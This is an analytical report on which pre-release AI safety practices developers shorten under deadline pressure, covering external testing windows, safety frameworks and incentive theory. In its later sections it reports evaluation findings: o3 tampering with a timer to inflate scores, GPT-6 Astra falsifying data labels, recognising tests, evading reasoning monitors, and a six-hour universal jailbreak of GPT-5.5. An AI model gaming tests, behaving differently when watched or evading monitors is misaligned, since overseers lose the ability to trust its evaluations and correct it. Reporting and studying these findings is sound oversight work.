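# Which safety practices get cut first when AI development is time-pressured

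## The safety work before a model's release, and what counts as a cut

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, most of them test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, add safeguards, and publish a report of their findings. Much of this work was voluntary at first, and all of it takes time. A developer is under time pressure when a launch date, a rival's release or a threat makes each week of delay damaging, which gives it a reason to do less of this work. The record of company behavior from 2024 to 2026 is long enough to partly show which practices developers give up first.

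AI companies made most of the relevant promises within a short period. By the spring of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More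 companies joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the number at twenty. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

### From trained model to release

The developer's own staff test first. At OpenAI in 2024, the Preparedness team did this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the team to rate models from "low" to "critical" for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The team had to look for the worst case, which requires elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools or extra training) and tests on versions with and without safeguards. Testing also had to start early, on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests whenever "effective compute", a measure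 of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had more than doubled. The Seoul signatories made a looser promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

Nobody outside the company sees these pre-deployment evaluations unless the company publishes them. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it had evaluated the model under its framework and that the risk was medium or lower. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written that month, pointed out that OpenAI had published neither the tests nor a report on the results.

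Some developers also bring in external evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testing window runs from the evaluator's first access to the model's release or the end of testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: outside teams run their own tests, outside teams review OpenAI's methods, or specialists in a field such as biology try the model and score how much it helps. For GPT-5, outside testers received early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning.

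External evaluation, unlike internal evaluation, has an outside witness, because the tester knows when access began and what it had no time to finish. But the tester may not be free to tell anyone. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It also offers to pay all of them, though never on condition of a particular result. Developers in general "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that draw on non-public information (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

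The obligation to allow outside testing was also the weakest in 2024. In Seoul, the companies agreed to consider outside results "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework provided for independent audits, but let its own advisory group or leadership decide how often they would happen. METR found that all three early frameworks expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which is weaker than a commitment to have it. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before deployment. In late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

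If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer's safety and security teams build safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers), restrict who gets access, and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Outsiders can attack the released product and report where the refusals fail, but they cannot inspect the security around the weights. The firmest promises of 2024 concerned safeguards. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below them. OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had even made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or withhold release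 if safeguards were inadequate.

The next step is a review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, does this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group bases its review on a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and, if the model is dangerous enough to need one, a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections against harm. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The leadership may also decide without consulting the group, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk assessments and any release plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

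Outsiders see the release date but little of the argument that led to it. If a review group asked for two more weeks and the chief executive refused, the public would probably learn of it from a leak or a former employee. In Seoul the companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to this work, but they left themselves to judge what was sufficient.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a model and reports its safety tests. Anyone can check whether it exists. The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to be open about how they carried out their other commitments. They exempted information that would increase risk, or that was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify its release. They were to share fuller details with trusted actors such as their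 home governments. Which details to share, and with whom, was still unsettled when Belfield (2025) took up the question in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* California and the European Union now require some of this by law, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply.

After release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and misbehaviour. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for monitoring misuse, and the task has since grown. Whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools, OpenAI monitors it for signs that it is acting against its instructions or its users' interests. Outsiders cannot observe this monitoring, but they do find problems it missed.

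Staff often use a model for their own work before its public release. The Seoul text does not mention such internal deployment, an omission that *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* called regrettable at the time. Practice has since changed, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model.

### What counts as a cut

A cut is a safety practice that a developer shortens, postpones, thins, drops or makes conditional, compared with what it did or promised before.

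A developer shortens a practice when, for example, it gives an outside tester a month with one model and a week with the next. A small case of postponement is documented from October 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed (Anthropic, 2026). It also disclosed a case of thinning, in which it ran some evaluations without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or taking many answers and keeping the best. Those evaluations may have understated what the model could do, though Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial understatement to be low.

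The usual example of a dropped practice is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. OpenAI's 2025 framework is an example of making a practice conditional. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

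Whether a company has made a cut can depend on whether its conduct is compared with what it did before or with what it promised. By Nolan's account, xAI had published no safety testing for versions of Grok before Grok 4 either, so it cut nothing relative to its past practice, but it did relative to the promises it made in Seoul. Both comparisons are legitimate. Under either one, though, a company that never tested or promised much has little to cut, while a company with a detailed policy can fall short in many ways, so a longer list of cuts is not evidence that a company is less careful.

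*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found their commitments so loosely worded that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54% on the assessment, three times the median.

### Three explanations for the same fact

A developer may shorten a test because it ran out of time, because it found a faster way to do the same work, or because it concluded that the risk the test addressed was less likely or less serious than it had thought. A shorter test therefore does not prove that the developer was rushed.

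OpenAI made the efficiency argument openly in 2025. It wrote that new models were coming out more often because advances in reasoning had reduced the training that each improvement required. It therefore needed automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, to keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment". Slower "deep dives", with human experts and outside testers, would check the automated results. This is a reasonable way to run a testing programme, but if releases come faster partly because rivals are close behind, then efficiency and time pressure both explain the automation.

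In 2023 OpenAI planned to run safety drills to rehearse emergencies, with a recommended minimum of one a year. One stated purpose was to stress-test the organisation's response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". In 2025 it "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses, and called this the more durable approach. Replacing a practice with one that does only part of its job is a cut, whatever the motive, and red-teaming doesn't test the management, as the drills were meant to do.

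Timing is the best evidence of whether a practice shrank because of time pressure or for another reason, such as a more efficient method. If time pressure is the cause, the practice should shrink when a launch date or a rival's release is near and recover when the schedule loosens. A more efficient method would save time in quiet months too. Testers' accounts also help, because testers who finished their work don't usually complain that they had too few days.

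Running the slow and fast tests on the same model would show whether the fast ones are more efficient or just find less. OpenAI designed its deep dives partly for this purpose, and publishing both sets of results would settle much of the question. If users discover dangerous behaviour in the first week after release that the older tests would have caught, that counts against the claim of efficiency.

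A company that has really changed its judgement should have a dated reason on record, based on evidence about the risk, and should apply the new judgement to later models whatever their launch dates. Its changes should also sometimes lead to more caution, because a developer that only ever softened its view of the risk, and only in the weeks before a launch, would be much harder to believe. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a change that lengthened the schedule. After a security incident, and early evidence that its coming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models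 for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and accepted monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Even with these tests, some cases are hard to classify. After its three-day overrun, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This halved the scheduled frequency of testing, but the missed deadline came from the safety policy itself rather than a launch, and Anthropic's teams had used the extra days to improve the evaluations. The longer interval was a cut unless the later evaluations included the techniques that the earlier ones lacked.

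### The practices to compare

The comparison covers five practices: external testing, internal testing, documentation, safety staff and teams, and pause commitments. Safety staff and teams supply the labour for every step of the release process, so losing them may lead to a less thorough test or a late system card months later.

Some of these cuts are easier to see than others. Anyone can notice on launch day that a system card is missing. Departing researchers often announce their reasons, and a rewritten pause commitment can be compared with the original. Outside testers may or may not be free to disclose how many days they had. If a company quietly ran half its usual internal tests, there might be no public trace. A simple count of known cuts would therefore put documentation near the top and internal testing near the bottom, even if companies cut both equally often. For the same reason,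 a lack of reported cuts to internal testing is only weak evidence that there were none.

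## What theory says a deadline squeezes first

Safety testing is vulnerable to deadlines partly because its final stage comes late in the schedule. The final tests need the trained model, so they can't start until training ends. If the launch date doesn't move, each week that training overruns leaves one week less for testing.

Suppose a developer plans sixteen weeks of training and four weeks of testing, with the launch fixed for the end of week twenty. If training takes nineteen weeks, it overruns by 19%, but testing shrinks from four weeks to one, a 75% cut. Because training was planned to last four times as long as testing, each 1% of overrun removes 4% of the testing time, and a 25% overrun would leave none.

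The loss of useful work may be even larger. If testers need half a week to set up their tools and get used to the model, the overrun cuts their productive time from three and a half weeks to half a week, a loss of 86%. They also have no time to find a fault, wait for a fix and test again.

Overruns are normal in software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, Brooks noted that a large project chains many tasks end to end, so the chance that all of them go well is tiny. If five independent tasks each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Brooks called testing "usually the most mis-scheduled part of programming" and recommended giving it half the schedule. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had planned for that much testing, but most ended up needing it. Many were on schedule until system testing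 began, so their managers learned of the delay just before delivery, when each extra day cost the most.

Adding staff rarely saves the launch date, because newcomers need training and much of the testing has to happen in sequence. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The manager's remaining options are to postpone the launch or openly reduce the task. If the manager does neither, the team will reduce the task anyway by rushing the design and leaving testing incomplete. An AI developer can also stop training on time and release a weaker model, but that gives up some of what the launch was for. Extra computing power helps with automated tests, which can run in parallel, but much less with studies in which human experts work with a model for days.

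Testing checkpoints during training, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023, reduces the problem because an overrun then shortens only the tests on the final version. How much this helps depends on how much the model changes in the last weeks of training, and on whether the safeguards were in place when testers examined it.

Research on ordinary software fits this account. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found more research on quality assurance than on any other stage of development, perhaps because it comes last before release. This only shows which stages researchers studied most. More direct evidence of cuts comes from the interviews behind one simulation model in the review, which found that developers under time pressure worked harder but also began to omit requirements, code reviews, documentation and tests of individual pieces of code. The pattern extends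 beyond software. Officials building the next US presidential aircraft say the compressed testing time is their programme's biggest risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

### Measured and unmeasured work

The arithmetic treats the launch date as fixed, so it doesn't explain why a company would keep the date and cut the tests. Economists' explanation is that anyone can check whether a date was met, but few people can check the quality of a test. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when one person has some tasks that are easy to check and others that are hard to check.

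In a two-task version of their model, an employer hires a worker who puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one the employer cannot. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a noisy signal of the measured task, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². The wage is αx + β, in which β is a fixed salary and α is the strength of the reward. The worker dislikes risk to a degree r, and so chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

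αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The worker raises t₁ until a little more effort would cost exactly α, and raises t₂ until a little more would cost anything at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so t₂ need not be zero even though nobody pays for it. Now let subscripts on C stand for its derivatives. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes the other more tiring, as it does when both compete for the same hours. Differentiating the worker's two conditions gives

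dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is positive under the model's assumptions, so the whole expression is negative. A stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, even if the worker cares about both. The employer, who wants the largest joint surplus, should therefore set

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The top line is the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the employer should offer no reward for the measured task.

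One of the paper's own examples is home remodelling contracts, which seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the homeowner being able to measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the builder can move hours freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality takes all the hours away from attention to detail, and a job done without care is worthless, so a flat fee is better. Commercial clients, who can specify and check quality, do reward punctuality in their contracts.

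Everyone in an AI company can see whether a product team met its launch date. Only a specialist can tell whether a biology evaluation drew out the model's full abilities, and perhaps only after repeating it. If bonuses, promotions and rising share values depend on the launch, staff will spend less time on that evaluation. The company has the same incentives, because its customers and investors see the release and the benchmark scores. The homeowner could choose a flat fee, but nobody sets the reward for an early AI launch, and a rival's release raises it. Formal models of AI races start from this fact.

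In this model, an employer can protect the neglected task by measuring it better, weakening the reward for the other task, or giving the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if two workers put in different amounts of effort, one should take all the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other all the easiest. A separate safety team fits this advice. But the workers in the model control their own hours, and a safety team often doesn't. A manager whose reward depends on the launch can still cut the team's four weeks to one.

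The paper is about pay, and its authors thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Many safety researchers also care about their work for its own sake, which in the model gives them a higher starting t₂ but doesn't stop t₂ from falling as α rises.

Robert Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) models shortcuts that developers take secretly. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts the kind of case he had in mind, in which a manufacturer's developers, working towards a deadline for a new plant, took a shortcut that shut the plant down. In the model, each of two developers faces an unrealistic deadline with probability p, and must then either admit the delay or secretly cut quality. Admitting it harms the developer's career prospects by K if the colleague appears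 to be on time. A single shortcut harms both developers by Q, through the company's reputation. If the colleague is honest, the expected harm from admitting a delay is (1 − p)K, because the colleague appears to be on time only when their own deadline was realistic. Honesty is therefore the better choice once p reaches 1 − Q/K. This implies that very frequent unrealistic deadlines could improve quality, because lateness would stop being shameful.

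Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested this on students. In their first experiment, 48 students made abstract choices with money at stake. When 40% of deadlines were unrealistic, students took a shortcut in 75% of the unrealistic cases, and when 90% were unrealistic they did so in 21%. In the second, 124 students wrote simple web pages, and the figure fell from 58% to 40%. They read the results as support for Austin. But the harsher condition had more than twice as many unrealistic deadlines, and shortcuts in the web-page experiment rose from 26% to 36% of all deadlines. That is discouraging for a company that wants fewer skipped tests in total. The more useful lesson for AI is that lateness hurts a developer when its rivals are on time, so developers should find it easier to postpone a launch for safety reasons when their rivals are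 late too.

### Drift from one release to the next

A company that releases several models a year faces one deadline after another, and the effects can build up. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research on industrial accidents to explain how. He described people in an organisation as working within three limits. Beyond one the business fails, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Management pushes for lower costs and people look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People also vary how they work from day to day, which gives them many chances to find cheaper and easier methods. The organisation drifts to the safety limit without anyone deciding to take more risk. Rasmussen interpreted the court reports on several industrial disasters, including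 Chernobyl, in this way.

Several layers of defence can hide the drift. If three safeguards cover the same danger, skipping one has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on the shortcuts people in other departments have taken. In an AI release, the layers include internal tests, outside tests, classifiers and monitoring. A developer that drops the outside tests once will probably see nothing go wrong, either because the model was harmless or because another layer worked. The shorter process then becomes the starting point for the next release.

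*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce the drift, but not that companies in general behave this way.

Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could keep an organisation from drifting towards the limit of safe operation only for as long as they continued. He preferred to show people where that limit was and let them practise working near it. This is harder with AI because a developer learns how close a new model is to being dangerous mostly by testing it, and deadlines shorten that testing.

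The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel is more forgiving of shortcuts. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) defines the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off as the choice that people and organisations almost always make between time spent preparing a task and time spent doing it. In his example, air traffic controllers at Frankfurt shorten the standard phrases and save 1.7 seconds on a message. With about 700 messages an hour at busy times, saving even one second on each frees up eleven minutes. Hollnagel argues that such trade-offs are necessary and usually succeed, and that people condemn them only with hindsight.

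Frequent success can hide a danger. Hollnagel retells an old case of a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers more than 1,500 times before he lost a thumb. AI companies have released far fewer frontier models than that, so a run of uneventful launches is weak evidence that a reduced safety process is safe.

Common excuses for saving time also apply when several groups check the same thing. Hounsgaard (2018) lists seventeen, including "It will be checked later by someone else" and "It has been checked earlier by someone else". A developer's own testers could skip a check because they expect an outside evaluator to do it later, while the evaluator skips it because they assume the testers have already done it.

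### When fear of scandal protects safety work

A serious objection to this is that companies have a selfish reason to protect their safety work, especially when they are in a hurry. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, lost customers and public disgrace.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people who own an asset look after it without being rewarded for doing so, because they gain or lose when its value changes. A company's reputation is such an asset. If poor testing damages it, the owners will want good testing even though no customer can measure how good the testing is. The managers who set the schedule may be less careful, because they own only part of the company and may have left before the damage appears.

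The best evidence on when the objection holds is *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, that compared weapons programmes with leading commercial firms. After spending about $500 million replacing flawed Pentium processors, Intel changed its testing. Its later processors were better and took no longer to develop, although they were many times more complex. After serious late problems with its 747-400 airliner, Boeing tested the 777-200 much more thoroughly in advance and reduced changes, errors and rework by over 60%. Product managers at these firms wanted to hear about faults because finding them early saved money.

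Managers in the weapons programmes had reasons to postpone difficult tests, because testing mainly served the testers and the officials above the managers, and a failed test could endanger funding. Under pressure to field the THAAD missile defence system early, managers cut back component and ground tests and overruled the testers who objected. Eight flight tests in a row then failed, several because of problems that ground tests could have caught, and development took eight years instead of four. A more recent GAO report adds that programmes often blame testing for delays when it has only exposed plans that were unrealistic from the start.

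GAO picked its commercial firms because they were leaders, and both Intel and Boeing had improved their testing only after costly failures. Still, the comparison suggests that fear of scandal works when harm appears soon, people can trace it to the product, and the company suffers most of the damage. An AI model that insults customers in its first week meets all three conditions. If a model gives someone slight but real help with a biological weapon, the harm may come years later, investigators may never connect it to the model, and most of the victims will be outside the company. Liability is also weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. And a developer that expects a late launch to leave it permanently behind may accept a risk to its reputation that it would otherwise refuse.

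### What the theories predict

Together these arguments give five predictions that the record of AI releases can test.

1. Work at the end of the schedule shrinks first. Tests on the final model should lose more time than tests on checkpoints, and they should lose most when training has run late.
2. Developers cut what outsiders cannot see before they cut what outsiders can. Elicitation should get thinner before a system card goes missing.
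3. Work that carries no penalty for omission goes before work that a law or contract requires. Voluntary practices should become more reliable once they are compulsory.
4. Work that mainly benefits other people goes before work that benefits the company. Tests for rare, catastrophic misuse should suffer more than tests of whether the product works.
5. Safeguards that also protect the product survive. Developers should keep up the security around model weights even though outsiders cannot inspect it, because a thief who copied the weights would have the product.

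The predictions can conflict. A system card comes last, which makes it more likely to be cut, but everyone can see whether it exists, so a rushed developer might publish it late or with little detail before dropping it altogether. THAAD's managers cut their early tests and kept the flight tests, which suggests that visibility can matter more than position in the schedule. Internal tests are largely hidden from outsiders, which makes them easier to cut, but the developer learns things from them that it wants to know about its own product.

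The theories also differ on what happens after a launch. If the schedule alone shortens testing, testing time should recover when the next deadline is looser, whereas under Rasmussen's theory it should stay short. Safety teams and pause commitments are not tasks in a launch schedule, so his idea of slow drift fits them better than the explanation that a late training run leaves less time for testing. Pause commitments are also hardest to keep when they apply.

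External testing is the most vulnerable of the five practices to deadline pressure. It needs a nearly finished model, so it comes late, and much of its benefit goes to the public rather than the developer. It is also often confidential, and in 2024 it was voluntary.

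## How long outside testers had with each model

The length of the testing window is the most direct measure of how much time a developer allows for outside scrutiny. Developers and testers have published enough dates to roughly track it from September 2024 to September 2026.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected most of them from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The author then made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to go to the originals. Two of the entries hold up against first-hand accounts. METR wrote that it received an early GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before release, and OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work on them "spanned 15 days".

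Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4 for a week. The most recent testing period, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Model | Release | Tester | Published window | Weekdays | Source |
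|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 | OpenAI; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | not named | a week | 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 | miclchen |
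| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 9 or 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
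| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | 3 at most | OpenAI |

The weekday column counts Mondays to Fridays between the published dates. Where there are no dates, it counts five days per week. OpenAI's 15 days for o3 and the three weeks in METR's report may well be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

Even the weekday figures can overstate how long testers spent testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of UK AISI, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". It presumably spent the rest setting up, running automated tests and writing up the results.

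### Four working weeks as a yardstick

Two documents from 2025, both quoted by miclchen, give a figure for how long testing should take. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the bloc's AI law, states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions that outside evaluators need, gives the same figure and describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

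The median window in the table is five weekdays, a quarter of the 20-business-day standard, and nine of the twelve windows are six weekdays or fewer. GPT-5 comes closest to the standard. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had access through the day before release, it had exactly 20 weekdays, which would meet the standard, but it is unclear whether its access lasted that long. METR said its own work took three weeks.

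Neither document calls for 20 days in every case, and a small update to a familiar model should need less. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on models it had already assessed, so two weeks may have been reasonable. That is harder to argue for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity.

The Code came out in July 2025, after five of the testing windows in the table. It has had no obvious effect on the time testers get. The median window was five weekdays before the Code came out and six afterwards.

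### Short throughout, with one run of exceptions

The apparent fall in testing windows from months to days may reflect a difference in what the figures measure. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. Outside red-teamers started on GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. Both figures cover whole campaigns, in which any one person may have had the model for only a few days, while the table covers individual organisations. Google's statement that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024 is closer to what the table measures, but too vague to compare.

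Following one tester with one developer gives a fairer comparison. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5 to two to three weeks with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models was always short, at less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, all within five months. The only testing periods in the table longer than eight days are METR's with OpenAI between April and November 2025.

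Windows were short from the start, apart from that one run of exceptions, so the series doesn't show a steady fall. The three windows from 2026 were three, six and three weekdays long. That could be the beginning of a decline, but they come from three different testers working with two developers.

METR's testing window tripled between February and August 2025, so OpenAI could lengthen outside testing even while releasing models quickly. This also counts against a simple version of Rasmussen's drift, in which a shortened process becomes the new normal. The clearest cut in the table is in the testing time for Opus 4.6. UK AISI had half as many weekdays with it as with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about ten weeks earlier.

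The dates alone can't show that a deadline caused this. If late training runs squeeze testing, as the theory predicts, testers would have started later than they expected, but only their actual start dates are public. The most direct sign of haste is Anthropic's statement that the outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround".

The published windows may also be a skewed sample. Many models had outside tests of unknown length, and miclchen warns that the known ones may not represent the industry. A tester given three days has more reason to mention it, as a warning about the results, than one given two months, so the series may look worse than the reality. But developers control much of what is published. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a June 2026 model, METR acknowledged that OpenAI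 had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

### What testers could not do

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts and attacks, which tends to find only the obvious weaknesses. Evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model use tools, or repeat failed runs, so they may miss abilities that a determined user would find. Twenty business days would allow them to design tests for the particular model and repeat them enough for reliable statistics. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 was short by this standard. Charnock and colleagues base their claims on published practice and earlier research, not on an experiment that gave evaluators different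 amounts of time with the same model, so it is unknown how much more evaluators miss when they have less time.

METR's short evaluation of o3 raised questions that METR did not have time to answer. METR described the evaluation as preliminary and noted that it had taken "only three weeks". o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. On one task, which was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. A model that cheats to raise its score might also be able to lower it deliberately to hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's summary, it would not necessarily have been detectable there, and reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. METR concluded that o3 did not appear to pose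 a significant catastrophic risk. It also cautioned that tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances, and suggested testing during development as well.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" to develop. It received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo's testing time was shorter than those dates suggest. Declining to give a verdict was probably better than giving a weak pass that readers might mistake for a strong one. But the launch went ahead, so Anthropic lost little more than an endorsement.

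Seven months later, Apollo did publish results on GPT-6 Astra after three days of testing, two of them with access fast enough to run very large numbers of tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do.

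Apollo did not have enough time to find out what the data meant. At one of the highest effort settings, Astra's written reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting the figure was 51%. Models may behave well only when they treat a situation as a test. Because these statements were so common and the testing time was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. More runs of the same task would not have helped much, because Apollo needed scenarios that Astra would treat as real, and people have to design those and try them out.

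UK AISI did not complete its agentic tests of Astra, and it said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Its other tests had found two abilities that could help a model evade monitors that read its reasoning. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also obeyed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. The natural next step was to test whether Astra, working as an agent, could actually get past a monitor. The only public results on that question come from OpenAI, which ran its own tests and found that Astra could sometimes get past the company's monitors when told to.

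A short window also leaves little time to test a fix. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration, but did not give lack of time as the reason. A tester that finds a serious fault near the end of its window can check the fix only if the developer extends its access or delays the launch.

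### Early checkpoint or late start

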